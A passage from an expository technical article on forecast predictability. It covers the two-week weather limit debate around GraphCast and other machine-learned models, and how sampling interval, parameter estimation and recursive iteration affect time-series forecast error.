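Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model that forecasts in 6-hour steps. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model. Then they worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would reduce the error, made those changes, and repeated this many times. The search used the actual weather of the following two weeks, so nobody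 could have made these forecasts at the time.

The adjusted starting states reduced the mean squared error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. Vonich and Hakim extended the search to 32 days for 61 of the dates. For those dates, the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for useful skill, until day 27.5. They argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should give such results.

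The search may have compensated for faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Part of the gap may have other causes, since Pangu-Weather works on a finer grid and accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast uses.

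In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed for 36 dates in 2017 and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights to fit the next ten days. This reduced the error by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the weights separately for each day reduced it by 87 percent. When they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the error reduction from the new starting state fell from 79 to 31 percent in GraphCast and rose from 14 to 21 percent in Pangu-Weather.

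A close fit to past weather is therefore weak evidence that the starting state was more accurate. The search adjusts 10.8 million numbers to match weather that has already happened, and a chaotic model can reach very different futures from slightly different starts. The search may therefore find a run that resembles the real weather even if no measurement made at the start could have identified it. Vonich and Hakim now say the new results make it less certain that their 30-day hindcasts are evidence of a longer intrinsic limit.

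### Do machine-learned models have the fast small-scale growth?

The GraphCast result would be stronger evidence if machine-learned models amplified small errors as the atmosphere is thought to do. Selz and Craig gave six such models the same tiny perturbations as ICON. Pangu-Weather and Aurora had no fast initial error growth, and their usable horizon kept lengthening as the initial error shrank. GraphCast had fast growth and a limit of about 15 days, but the growth came from numerical noise spread over the globe, whereas in ICON it was concentrated in areas of rain. The fast growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on CPUs instead of GPUs.

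Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four models designed to produce many possible forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over five days, as Lorenz's argument requires. At a wavelength of about 400 km, only the probabilistic version of NeuralGCM started with a spread well below saturation, and its spread did not reach saturation. The other three were already saturated at that scale, so the experiment could not test whether they would amplify a much smaller error there.

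The training data may explain the missing growth. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true one. Networks trained on every variable at every time step had roughly the right exponent and fast growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. A network can apparently learn the average effect of small, fast motions without reproducing their error growth.

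This would mean that machine-learned models can forecast well but provide poor evidence about the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly in the real atmosphere, in which case it would be correct for the models to omit them. No one can rerun the atmosphere from a slightly different state, so the case for fast error growth rests on physics-based simulations. The dispute matters little for today's forecasts, since in the ICON model the small scales set the limit only after the initial error fell to about a tenth of its present size.

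### Estimating the growth rate from forecast errors

Taking logarithms of the exponential law gives ln e(t) = ln e(0) + λt, so chaotic growth appears as a straight line with slope λ when the logarithm of forecast error is plotted against the horizon. *FEG-Pro* (Velichko, N'Gbo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate λ from a single series whose equations are unknown. For each stretch of recent data, the method finds the three most similar stretches in the earlier part of the record and forecasts by averaging what followed them, giving closer matches more weight. It does this for many horizons, takes the geometric mean of the absolute errors at each one, and fits a line to the logarithms of those means. For data sampled from a continuous-time system, the horizon must be in clock time, or the slope will change with the sampling interval.

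The method works well when errors can grow for more than a few steps before leveling off. For the logistic map, it estimated a growth rate of 0.692 per step, against a true value of 0.693. For 13 versions of Lorenz's 1963 equations, its estimates were all too high, by less than 11 percent. It did badly on a map that multiplies small errors by ten at each step, giving 1.37 instead of 2.30. An error of 0.001 fills the whole range of such a map in about three steps, so most of the error curve is flat.

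Short records cause a similar problem because their closest matches are farther apart, so the error starts nearer its ceiling. With 100,000 points from one version of Lorenz's equations, the estimate was 0.92, close to the true value of 0.90. With fragments of about 780 points, it averaged 0.37 and varied widely.

A rising error curve alone is not evidence of chaos. The RMSE of a random walk grows by 41 percent between the first and second steps, the same as for a chaotic system whose error doubles every two steps, but by only 5 percent between the tenth and eleventh. On a logarithmic scale, the random walk's curve bends, while chaotic growth stays straight until it nears saturation. Velichko and colleagues therefore report the curve's curvature and roughness along with its slope, and advise against reading the slope as a Lyapunov exponent when a straight line fits the curve poorly.

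A straight line can fit the data closely and still give an inaccurate slope. In one test, on an equation with delayed feedback, the line explained 99.8 percent of the variation, yet the estimated slope was nearly twice the reference value, which was close to zero.

Model error can also change how fast forecast error grows. In Lorenz's 1982 data, the error of the actual forecasts grew about twice as fast as the difference between two runs of the model. In Vonich and Hakim's adjusted GraphCast forecasts, the squared error doubled only every 5.8 days, although the squared difference between two slightly different GraphCast runs doubled about once a day. Vonich and Hakim caution that the slower rate is not the rate at which errors grow in the atmosphere, because it describes only the errors that their adjustment failed to remove.

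## Dividing the same period into more points

Chaotic error growth depends on elapsed time rather than the number of steps, as long as the dynamics are the same. Error from random shocks also depends on elapsed time if the model has the right form and its coefficients suit the sampling interval. If the forecaster has to estimate those coefficients, sampling the same period more finely improves some of the estimates a great deal and others hardly at all.

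### One process at several resolutions

If a stock follows a monthly AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and shocks of standard deviation σ = 1, and every month has 30 days, a daily AR(1) for the same series must keep 90 percent of a deviation after 30 steps. Its φ is therefore the thirtieth root of 0.9, which is 0.9965. The combined effect of 30 daily shocks must also have the same variance as one monthly shock, which is 1. That combined variance is σ²(1 − φ⁶⁰)/(1 − φ²), where σ and φ are the daily values, so the daily σ is 0.192.

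For a forecast one year ahead, the monthly model has an error variance of (1 − 0.9²⁴)/(1 − 0.9²) = 4.84. The daily model needs 360 steps, and its formula contains 0.9965⁷²⁰, which equals 0.9²⁴ apart from rounding. Its error variance is also 4.84. The same conversion works for any interval.

| Sampling interval | Steps in one year | φ per step | σ per step | Error variance after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
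| Year | 1 | 0.282 | 2.201 | 4.84 |
| Quarter | 4 | 0.729 | 1.570 | 4.84 |
| Month | 12 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 4.84 |
| Day | 360 | 0.9965 | 0.192 | 4.84 |
| Hour | 8,640 | 0.99985 | 0.039 | 4.84 |

The daily model has thirty times as many shocks as the monthly one, but each has a variance of only 0.037. The variances of thirty daily shocks sum to 1.11, slightly more than the monthly shock variance of 1, because the shocks early in a month have partly faded by its end.

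People who argue that more steps must mean more error usually assume that each step adds the same error, however short it is. If a forecaster changed φ to its daily value but left σ at 1, the error variance after a year would be 131 and the RMSE would be 11.5 instead of 2.2. The model would then describe a different, much more volatile series. The opposite mistake is to change σ to its daily value but leave φ at 0.9. Deviations would then fade within weeks, and the forecast error would level off at an RMSE of 0.44.

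Other autoregressions convert in a similar way, though with more algebra. *Temporal Aggregation of Univariate Linear Time Series Models* (Silvestrini and Veredas, 2005) shows that the coarse model's decay rates are the fine model's raised to the power k, where k is the number of fine intervals in a coarse one. The model's form can also change. A random walk is still a random walk when sampled less often, but *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time* (Mamingi, 2017) notes that adding up a flow that follows an AR(1) produces a series with an extra moving-average term.

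Models fitted separately at each interval do not always match so closely. Mamingi reports a study by Rossana and Seater in which changes in US unemployment needed an autoregression with 24 lags in monthly data. The quarterly model had four autoregressive and four moving-average terms, and the yearly series looked like a random walk. The yearly series may have too few data points to reveal structure that is still there. Forecasts from three such models can disagree about the same date even though the underlying process is the same.

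### When intermediate values carry information

In an AR(1) process, the latest value contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. A forecast made from month-end values is therefore as accurate as one made from daily values. In many other processes, the daily values between month-ends do improve the forecast.

If the forecaster knows the true model, the best forecast from the fine data has an expected squared error no larger than that of the best forecast from the aggregated data. Grigoryeva and Ortega restate this general theorem, which applies whether the target is the value at the end of a period or a weighted sum over it. It holds because anyone with the daily record can reconstruct the monthly one.

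More frequent readings can improve forecasts when each reading contains measurement error. Suppose the true level of a series is a random walk whose shocks have a variance of 1 per month, and each reading adds an unrelated error that also has a variance of 1. With a long record of monthly readings, the best estimate of the current level has an error variance of 0.62. Daily readings reduce this to 0.17 because the forecaster can average out much of the recent noise. This lowers the MSE by 0.45 at every horizon, but the percentage gain shrinks as new shocks accumulate. The MSE falls from 2.62 to 2.17, or 17 percent, for next month's reading, and from 13.62 to 13.17, or 3 percent, for a reading a year ahead.

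Totals lose information in another way. A two-month total does not show whether the second month was higher than the first, and the second month is the better guide to the next one. Silvestrini and Veredas analyse an AR(1) flow summed over pairs of periods. With φ = 0.9 and σ = 1 per month, their formulas give an MSE of 5.27 for forecasting the next two-month total from past two-month totals alone, compared with 4.61 from the monthly figures.

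### Estimating a drift

The simplest case of an estimated parameter is a random walk with an unknown drift. Let the drift be μ per unit of time and let the shocks have variance s² per unit of time, so that a step of length Δ has shock variance s²Δ. The forecaster estimates μ by the average change over a span S of past data. When she adds up the changes, every intermediate value cancels:

estimated μ = (last value − first value)/S

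Only two observations affect the estimate. Its error variance is s²/S, whether the record between them is yearly or hourly.

The forecast for a date T ahead is the last value plus T times the estimated drift. An error in the drift is multiplied by T, so it adds T² × s²/S to the error variance. The shocks after the forecast origin add s²T. These two errors are independent because the first comes from shocks before the origin, so the variances add up:

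MSE(T) = s²T + s²T²/S = s²T(1 + T/S)

The error variance does not depend on the sampling interval Δ. It exceeds the irreducible level by a fraction equal to the horizon divided by the span, so a forecast one year ahead from ten years of data has an error variance 10 percent above that level. If the horizon is as long as the span, the variance is twice the irreducible level and the RMSE is 41 percent higher. At horizons much longer than the span, the drift error dominates and the RMSE grows roughly in proportion to the horizon T instead of its square root.

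Share prices are a well-known example. In *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, Merton (1980) shows that the precision of an estimated average return depends only on the length of the period. He gives a typical mean return of 10 percent a year and a typical variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 20 percent. With the 52 years of data in his study, the standard error of the mean is therefore 2.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 400 years of data, and the true mean would almost certainly change during that time. Merton's result assumes a constant mean, so extending the record backwards helps only if the older data still describe the present.

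The ratio T/S matters even more when the forecaster compounds the estimated return. In *Optimal Estimation of the Risk Premium for the Long Run*, Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2002) take a mean log return of 10 percent, a standard deviation of 20 percent and 75 years of data. Compounding the average return for 40 years predicts that one dollar will grow to about $120, but an unbiased forecast is about $80, because compounding exaggerates overestimates more than underestimates. Estimating the return 2 points too high multiplies the 40-year forecast by 2.2, while estimating it 2 points too low multiplies the forecast by 0.45. These multiples average more than 1, so the forecast is too high on average. Sampling the same 75 years more often would not correct the bias, because it would not improve the estimate of the mean.

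### Volatility

The variance of returns is much easier to estimate. Each squared change adds evidence about the size of a typical shock, and the squares do not cancel as the changes themselves do. Merton shows that for n observations the standard error of the estimated variance is roughly √(2/n) times the variance. Over 52 years, yearly returns give a standard error of about 20 percent of the variance, and daily returns about 1 percent. Merton describes the yearly error as about nineteen times the daily one, the square root of 360.

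Even a short daily record therefore gives a useful estimate of volatility. With 30 daily returns, the standard error of the variance is about 26 percent of its value. The standard error of the mean return from the same month is 69 percentage points a year. Being able to estimate volatility from a short record is useful because volatility changes over time, so a forecaster needs to rely on recent data. In Merton's data, the average monthly variance for 1930 to 1934 was more than sixteen times that for 1962 to 1966.

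As the sampling interval shrinks, errors from the timing of trades eventually outweigh the benefit of a shorter interval. A closing price comes from the last trade of the day, which may have happened an hour or more before the market closed. Merton calculates that if the last trade of a week came an hour early, the measured interval is 167 hours instead of 168 and the variance estimate is off by 0.6 percent. For a six-hour trading day, the same hour causes an error of 16.7 percent. The effect is worse for a share index, because some of its shares react to the day's news only when they next trade, and the squared daily changes then understate the variance.

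A better estimate of volatility makes the stated uncertainty of a random walk forecast more accurate, but not the central forecast, which doesn't use volatility. A forecaster with ten years of daily prices may know the width of next year's error band quite precisely and still be very unsure where to centre it.

### Persistence and the long run

It is also hard to tell whether a series eventually returns to its mean. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller calculated the power of statistical tests, meaning how often they would correctly reject a random walk when the true process was a stationary AR(1). They held the span fixed and varied the number of observations. Over a wide range of parameter values, the power of two of the tests depended more on the span than on the number of observations. A third test, which counts runs of rises and falls, lost power rapidly once the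 number of observations passed a certain point.

The AR(1) above shows why. In ten years of monthly data, the usual large-sample formula gives the estimate of φ a standard error of 0.040, so the true value of 0.9 is 2.5 standard errors below the random-walk value of 1. Ten years of daily data have thirty times as many observations and reduce the standard error to 0.0014. But the daily φ of 0.9965 is also much closer to 1, so the distance is still 2.5 standard errors. Forty years of data would double that distance at either sampling interval.

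The same pattern appears in tests of whether two series that each wander without limit stay close to one another, a relationship that economists call *cointegration*. Mamingi describes a study by Otero and Smith of short-term and long-term US interest rates from 1959 to 1998, in monthly, quarterly and yearly averages. The tests detected the relationship at all three intervals with 30 or 40 years of data, but at none of them with only the last 10 or 20 years. They therefore detected it with 40 yearly observations but not with 240 monthly ones. The longer samples also include earlier years, so part of the difference could come from an unusually close relationship before 1979. When the data were taken at the end of each period instead of averaged, the tests detected the relationship only at the yearly interval.

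Finer data do help in estimating persistence if the original interval is very coarse. In our example, the fraction of a deviation that survives for a year is 0.28. Estimating this fraction directly from ten yearly values gives a standard error of about 0.30, so the estimate is nearly useless. Estimating φ from 120 monthly values and raising it to the twelfth power reduces the standard error to 0.15. Using 3,600 daily values reduces it only to 0.14. A deviation shrinks by half in six to seven months. Monthly data are frequent enough to capture most of that movement, which yearly data mostly miss, so daily data add little.

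That calculation supports the advice of Silvestrini and Veredas to estimate a model on the finer data and derive the yearly model from it by algebra. They point out that forecasters can then update the yearly model every month. However, how much finer data improve an estimate depends on the parameter, and they do not improve the estimate of a drift.

### Estimation error at different horizons

An error in the estimated drift affects the forecast steadily more as the horizon grows, but an error in φ matters less and less as the forecast returns to the mean.

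The h-step forecast of an AR(1) multiplies the current deviation by φʰ. If the estimate of φ is wrong by a small amount δ, then φʰ is wrong by about hφʰ⁻¹δ. With n observations, the variance of δ is about (1 − φ²)/n. Multiplying by the variance of the series gives the error added by estimation:

added MSE ≈ σ²h²φ²ʰ⁻²/n

The factor h² makes the added error grow at first, and the power of φ later makes it shrink. With φ = 0.9, σ = 1 and 50 monthly observations, the added error is 0.02 one month ahead, peaks at 0.30 after nine or ten months, and falls to 0.002 after four years. At twelve months it is 0.28, and with daily data over the same 50 months it would be 0.26. The difference is small because daily sampling increases the number of observations and the number of steps by the same factor.

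Beyond some horizon, this added error can fall faster than the irreducible error rises. In the monthly example, total MSE peaks at 5.33 at 20 months and then declines by only about 1 percent, towards 5.26. Ericsson and Marquez (1989), in *Exact and Approximate Multi-Period Mean-Square Forecast Errors For Dynamic Econometric Models*, compared an approximation of this kind with more exact results for the AR(1). They found it accurate and concluded that, for dynamics typical of economic models, total MSE often peaks between one and twelve periods ahead.

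This does not contradict the earlier proof that error cannot fall as the horizon lengthens in a stationary series. That proof applies to the best possible forecast, and a forecast with estimated coefficients is usually worse.

The fall also depends on knowing the mean of the series. If the forecaster must estimate the mean from the same 50 months, the estimate has an error variance of about 2.0 according to large-sample formulas, again whether the data are monthly or daily. This error adds little to the MSE of a near-term forecast, which depends mostly on the current value. It adds about 1.0 a year ahead and the full 2.0 at very long horizons. Total MSE then rises with the horizon throughout, and at long horizons error in the estimated mean adds far more to it than error in the estimated φ.

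Grigoryeva and Ortega give a more striking example of falling error. Their series is yₜ = εₜ + 0.3εₜ₋₁₀, where the shocks have a variance of 5. Each shock reappears at 30 percent of its size after ten steps and has no other later effect. The forecaster has 50 observations and estimates ten coefficients, one for each lag, without knowing that nine are zero. A one-step forecast uses all ten estimates. A ten-step forecast directly uses only the last, although the others affect it slightly because they are used to reconstruct past shocks. The irreducible MSE is 5 at each of the first ten steps, but estimation raises the total to about 6.0 at step 1 and about 5.2 at step 10.

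From step 11, no past shock affects the value being forecast, so the forecast is the mean and the MSE is 5.45. Forecasting the mean at every step would also give an MSE of 5.45, which is lower than the estimated model's MSE at each of the first six steps. Total error falls with the horizon here mainly because the short-horizon forecast relies on too many poorly estimated coefficients.

### Can aggregation reduce estimation error?

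The theorem that finer data are at least as good assumes a known model. Grigoryeva and Ortega report that Lütkepohl had earlier reached a stronger result for models with estimated coefficients. For these models, fitting and forecasting with the fine data always does better than doing both with the aggregated data, because the aggregated sample is smaller.

They then tested a third method, which estimates the model from the fine data, then aggregates both the model and the data to make the forecast. This hybrid sometimes beat the method that used fine data throughout. In the series with the ten-step echo, the original model's two-step forecast directly uses nine estimated coefficients, while the corresponding model of every second value has only five. Fewer coefficients mean less estimation error, and for this series, skipping every second value loses no relevant information.

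The advantage depended on the process and the horizon. In a model with one autoregressive and four moving-average terms, the hybrid did better at every horizon of three steps or more. In a larger model with three autoregressive and eleven moving-average terms, it did better at 3, 6, 9 and 10 steps. Grigoryeva and Ortega describe the gains as moderate. They used only 50 observations and chose models in which aggregation would lose little or no information. With a long record, such models would have little estimation error for the hybrid to reduce.

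These cases show that using every fine value in the final forecast can be a mistake when the coefficients are uncertain. They are not a reason to collect coarser data, since the hybrid still needs the fine record for estimation. *Forecasting Aggregated Time Series Variables* (Luetkepohl, 2009) reviews the classical rankings of such methods and discusses complications that invalidate them. A wrongly specified model can change the ranking, because the theorem assumes the true process.

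### Averaging the error over the path

So far the target has been a single date. A forecaster who predicts every point up to that date often reports the average error over all the points, and this average does depend on how many points there are.

For a random walk without drift, the MSE at elapsed time t is s²t. If we average it over the H points at Δ, 2Δ and so on up to T, we get

average MSE = s²Δ(1 + 2 + … + H)/H = s²(T + Δ)/2

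Dividing the period more finely lowers the average, because more of the points lie close to the origin, where errors are small. The table shows the result for a one-year horizon and a shock variance of 1 per month.

| Sampling interval | Points in the average | Average MSE | MSE at the final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 12.00 | 12 |
| Quarter | 4 | 7.50 | 12 |
| Month | 12 | 6.50 | 12 |
| Day | 360 | 6.02 | 12 |

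The yearly and daily forecasts are equally good for the only date they share, but comparing the models by these averages would suggest that the daily one has half the squared error. Most of this apparent improvement comes from replacing one yearly point with four quarterly ones. Going from months to days changes the average by only 7 percent.

The effect is weaker when error saturates early. In the AR(1) with φ = 0.9, the average over a year is 3.54 for monthly points and 3.35 for daily ones, compared with 4.84 for the single yearly point. White noise shows no effect because the error is the same at every step. A fair comparison between two resolutions uses dates that both forecasts cover, such as the ends of months.

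### Intervals that must all hold

The chance of getting the whole path right also depends on the number of points. If each of 12 months has a separate 95 percent prediction interval and the errors are independent, the probability that all 12 intervals contain the actual values is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. For 365 daily intervals, it is 0.95³⁶⁵, or about 1 in 135 million.

Each interval is still correct. The probability is low because the series must stay inside its limits on every day, which is a stricter condition than staying inside them on any one day. A water company needs this probability to estimate the chance of a reservoir running dry at any time in the year, but not to forecast the level on 31 December.

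Errors along a path are seldom independent, because errors at different horizons share many of the same shocks. Grigoryeva and Ortega give the general formula. In the notation used earlier, the covariance between the errors i and j steps ahead, where i is smaller, is

σ²(ψ₀ψⱼ₋ᵢ + ψ₁ψⱼ₋ᵢ₊₁ + … + ψᵢ₋₁ψⱼ₋₁)

Each term is the contribution of one shock that affects both dates. For a random walk, every weight is 1, so the covariance is iσ² and the correlation is √(i/j). The errors at months 11 and 12 have a correlation of 0.96, so if the interval for month 11 contains the actual value, the one for month 12 probably will too. The errors at months 1 and 12 have a correlation of only 0.29.

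This correlation greatly raises the chance that every interval contains the actual value. For a random walk with normal shocks, that chance is about 0.79 with 12 monthly points and about 0.53 with 365 daily ones. The daily figure is lower partly because the daily path includes many dates near the forecast origin, where the intervals are narrow and the errors are only weakly correlated with those at the end of the year. Adding points always lowers the chance, but each new point lowers it only slightly when neighbouring errors are nearly identical.

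### Building a joint band

A *joint prediction band* is a set of intervals wide enough for the whole path to stay inside with a stated probability. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which for a 95 percent band divides the 5 percent chance of failure equally among the points. With 12 points, each interval may miss the actual value with probability 0.42 percent. The chance that at least one interval misses cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most 5 percent regardless of how the errors are correlated.

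For normal errors, a 95 percent interval for a single point extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the forecast. The Bonferroni band extends 2.87 standard errors with 12 points and 3.81 with 365. Almost all of this extra width is necessary if the errors are independent, but much of it is unnecessary if they are strongly correlated.

Simulation makes use of the correlation:

1. Generate many possible future paths from the fitted model.
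2. At each step of each path, divide the distance from the forecast by the standard error for that step.
3. Record the largest of these ratios, ignoring signs, for each path.
4. Find the value that 95 percent of the recorded ratios do not exceed, and use it as the multiplier for every step.

For a random walk with 12 monthly points, the multiplier is about 2.59, so the band is 10 percent narrower than the Bonferroni one. The method works for any model that can generate complete paths, but not with a separate distribution for each date, because these do not show how errors on different dates are related.

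A joint band can also have the same width throughout. Such a band is wider than necessary near the origin, where a random walk has had little time to move, but it does not have to keep widening as the period is divided into more points. With normal shocks, the probability that a random walk rises above some level at any time before T is at most twice the probability that it is above that level at T, because a walk that has just reached the level is as likely to end above it as below it. Counting both the upper and lower limits, the chance of leaving the band is at most four times the chance of ending above the upper limit. Setting that last chance to 1.25 percent therefore keeps the chance of leaving the band to at most 5 percent, and it places each limit 2.24 times the final date's standard error from the forecast.

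That figure holds for 12 points, 365 points or a continuous record. At the final date, the band is only 14 percent wider than an ordinary 95 percent interval, whereas a Bonferroni band for 365 points is 94 percent wider. White noise has no such limit because its errors remain unrelated however many points there are, so the largest of 365 errors is usually larger than the largest of 12.

Estimating the parameters also widens the band, because an error in the drift moves every point on the path in the same direction. The simulation can allow for this by drawing a new drift for each path from a distribution centred on the estimate, with variance s²/S. If the span of past data is as long as the horizon, the standard error at the final date is then 41 percent larger than with a known drift, whether the path has 12 points or 365.

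## Recursive forecasts and the accumulation of model error

An error in an estimated drift has the same effect whether a forecast covers a year in 12 steps or 365. Some other model errors do more damage as the number of steps rises, most clearly in a recursive forecast. A daily model that forecasts a month ahead recursively runs 30 times, and each run after the first uses the model's earlier forecasts as input.

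### How one step's error reaches the next

Suppose an oven is 100 degrees above room temperature and keeps 85 percent of the difference each hour, but the forecaster's model uses a figure of 80 percent. Over three hours the true difference falls to 85, 72.25 and 61.41 degrees, while the recursive forecast gives 80, 64 and 51.2. The error grows from 5 to 8.25 to 10.21 degrees.

The error in the second hour has two parts. Even with the true value of 85 as input, the model would have forecast 68, 4.25 degrees too low. Its actual input was 80, which was 5 degrees too low, and the model carried 80 percent of that shortfall forward, adding another 4 degrees to the error.

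In general, let u be the error the model would make at a given step if its input were the true previous value. Let L be the model's *sensitivity*, the change in its output when its input changes by one unit. If e is the error of the recursive forecast, then

eₖ₊₁ ≈ uₖ₊₁ + L eₖ

Applying this h times gives

eₕ ≈ uₕ + L uₕ₋₁ + L² uₕ₋₂ + … + Lʰ⁻¹ u₁

For a linear model with one input, L is the fitted coefficient and the formula is exact. In a nonlinear model, the sensitivity changes from step to step. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies each one-step error by the product of the sensitivities at all later steps.

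The u terms contain random shocks as well as model errors. For an AR(1) with the correct φ, every u is a shock and L equals φ, so the sum is the irreducible error derived earlier. Error that accumulates under recursion therefore does not show that the model is bad. *Least Squares for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the same AR(1) formula and notes that forecasting papers reporting only training loss report only the first-step error.

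### Sensitivity below, equal to and above one

The effect of old errors depends on the size of L. The table assumes one-step errors of size 1 and a constant L. The "biased" values assume that every error has the same sign, and the "independent" values are RMSEs for unrelated errors.

| Steps | L = 0.9, biased | L = 0.9, independent | L = 1, biased | L = 1, independent | L = 1.1, biased | L = 1.1, independent |
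|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 10 | 3.2 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 30 | 5.5 | 164 | 38 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 100 | 10 | 138,000 | 30,000 |

When L is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step, so the accumulated error stays within a limit. For a constant one-step bias u, the limit is u/(1 − L), which is ten times u when L is 0.9. If this limit is within the forecaster's tolerance, model error never makes the forecast useless, although shocks still may.

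When L equals 1, each error remains in the forecast at full size. Biased errors then add up in proportion to the number of steps, and independent errors in proportion to its square root. In *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, Gross (2026) derives both rates for models that learn to advance a system's state by a short interval. Halving the one-step error doubles the usable horizon if the errors are biased and quadruples it if they are independent.

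Real one-step errors are rarely exactly independent. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation decays geometrically, the long-run RMSE is 1.7 times as large as for independent errors, but it still grows with the square root of the number of steps. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) finds the same two rates in reinforcement learning, where a program estimates the value of each state from its estimate for the next one. It also notes that negative correlation can slow the growth further. For example, errors that alternate between +1 and −1 never add up to more than 1.

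With L above 1, the error grows exponentially, as it does in a chaotic system. Gross's upper bound for a long forecast is

eₕ ≤ Lʰ (e₀ + u/(L − 1))

where e₀ is the error in the starting state and u is now the largest one-step error. The model's error at each step therefore acts like an additional error in the starting state, 1/(L − 1) times as large as u. If errors double every two days, this factor is 2.4 for a 24-hour step and 11 for a 6-hour step. With a perfect starting state and the same one-step error in both models, the bound for the 6-hour model reaches any given size about four days sooner. The reason is that shorter steps give the model more occasions to add errors of its own.

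In Gross's derivation, L is the sensitivity of the true system plus a second term, which is large if the model's misfit changes sharply from one state to another. A badly fitting model's forecast errors can therefore grow exponentially even if the system itself is stable and always returns to rest.

Fayaz and colleagues used minute-by-minute emission records from a cement plant to forecast nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide over the next 60 minutes. Their recursive forecasts diverged from the measured values within the first few minutes, which they attribute to this kind of compounding. A model that output all 60 values at once did better. Its average error for nitrogen oxides, across 3,000 randomly chosen starting times, levelled off near 7 percent after about nine minutes.

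In their formula, old errors grow only if the sensitivities are large enough. Fayaz and colleagues do not report the sensitivities, so the formula allows for compounding but does not establish it. In some of their examples, the recursive forecast had a physically implausible trend from the first minute, before any error could have accumulated, so part of the difference may come from the one-step model itself.

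### When finer steps increase the error

A shorter step brings L closer to 1, since a deviation fades less in a day than in a month. An AR(1) with a monthly φ of 0.9 has a daily φ of 0.9965. A constant bias can grow to 10 times its one-step size in the monthly model and 285 times in the daily model. Whether the daily forecast is worse depends on how much smaller its one-step bias is than the monthly model's.

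Suppose the one-step error is proportional to Δᵖ, where Δ is the sampling interval. A horizon T takes T/Δ steps. If the errors are biased and L is 1, the total is

(T/Δ) × cΔᵖ = cTΔᵖ⁻¹

where c is a constant. More steps make this total larger if p is below 1, leave it unchanged if p is 1, and make it smaller if p is above 1. If the errors are independent, their squares add up instead, so the RMSE is √(T/Δ) × cΔᵖ, which is proportional to Δ to the power p − ½. The threshold is then one half. Both thresholds also hold for other values of L if errors fade or grow at a fixed rate per unit of clock time.

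The table shows what happens to the accumulated error when the forecaster cuts the step to a tenth of its length.

| One-step error proportional to | Biased errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Δ⁰ (constant) | 10 times as large | 3.2 times as large |
| Δ^½ | 3.2 times as large | unchanged |
| Δ | unchanged | 0.32 times as large |
| Δ² | 0.1 times as large | 0.03 times as large |

Two earlier results are special cases. Random shocks are independent, and their standard deviation is proportional to Δ^½, at least for short steps. This is exactly the threshold for independent errors, which is why the AR(1) had the same error variance after a year at every sampling interval. An error in an estimated drift is a bias proportional to Δ, which is exactly the threshold for biases.

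When the error comes from the model's form, p depends on what the model can represent. Gross studies systems without shocks, in which the change over a short step is roughly the current rate of change times Δ. A model that cannot reproduce the rate of change has a one-step error proportional to Δ, so finer steps neither help nor hurt. If the model reproduces the rate exactly, the remaining error comes from how the rate changes during the step. This error is proportional to Δ² or a higher power, so finer steps help.

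Gross tested this on simulated chaotic systems, including the Halvorsen equations, whose rates of change contain squares of the variables but no higher powers. Models with only linear terms had a one-step error proportional to Δ. Adding second-degree terms made the error proportional to Δ², and with higher-degree terms it fell even faster as Δ shrank. The error stopped falling at a floor, which Gross attributes to the numerical accuracy of the simulation. The same scaling appeared when Gross kept only every second value of a finely sampled record, every third, and so on. A forecaster with real data can therefore estimate p by thinning the record and refitting the model.

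Once the one-step error reaches its floor, it no longer shrinks with Δ, so p is zero and shorter steps increase the accumulated error. Suppose the one-step bias is Δ² + 0.0001 and the horizon is 1. With steps of 0.1, ten biases of 0.0101 add up to 0.101. With steps of 0.01 the total is 0.02, and with steps of 0.001 it is 0.101 again. The best step is 0.01, where the two parts of the bias are equal. Gross's simulated data were almost free of noise, so the floor was extremely low. In field measurements it can be high enough to matter at ordinary sampling intervals.

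One-step accuracy is also easy to achieve when the steps are short, because the system changes little in each one. Gross gave a linear model 150 past values of the Halvorsen system, sampled at intervals of 0.01. Its one-step error was about one ten-millionth, yet its usable horizon was close to zero. The model extrapolated a smooth curve from neighbouring points, which works for a single step but does not reproduce the system's nonlinear behaviour.

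### Measurement noise and the shrinking slope

Measurement noise can push p to zero even when the forecaster has unlimited data. Take the AR(1) stock series with a monthly φ of 0.9, and suppose each reading contains an unrelated error that accounts for 5 percent of the variance of the readings. The forecaster ignores the noise, fits an ordinary one-step AR(1) to the readings and wants to forecast the reading one month ahead.

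The fitted slope is the covariance between neighbouring readings divided by the variance of a single reading. Noise in one reading is unrelated to noise in the next, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it increases the variance. The slope is therefore 0.95 times the true φ. The forecaster gets 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 from monthly readings and 0.95 × 0.9965 = 0.947 from daily readings.

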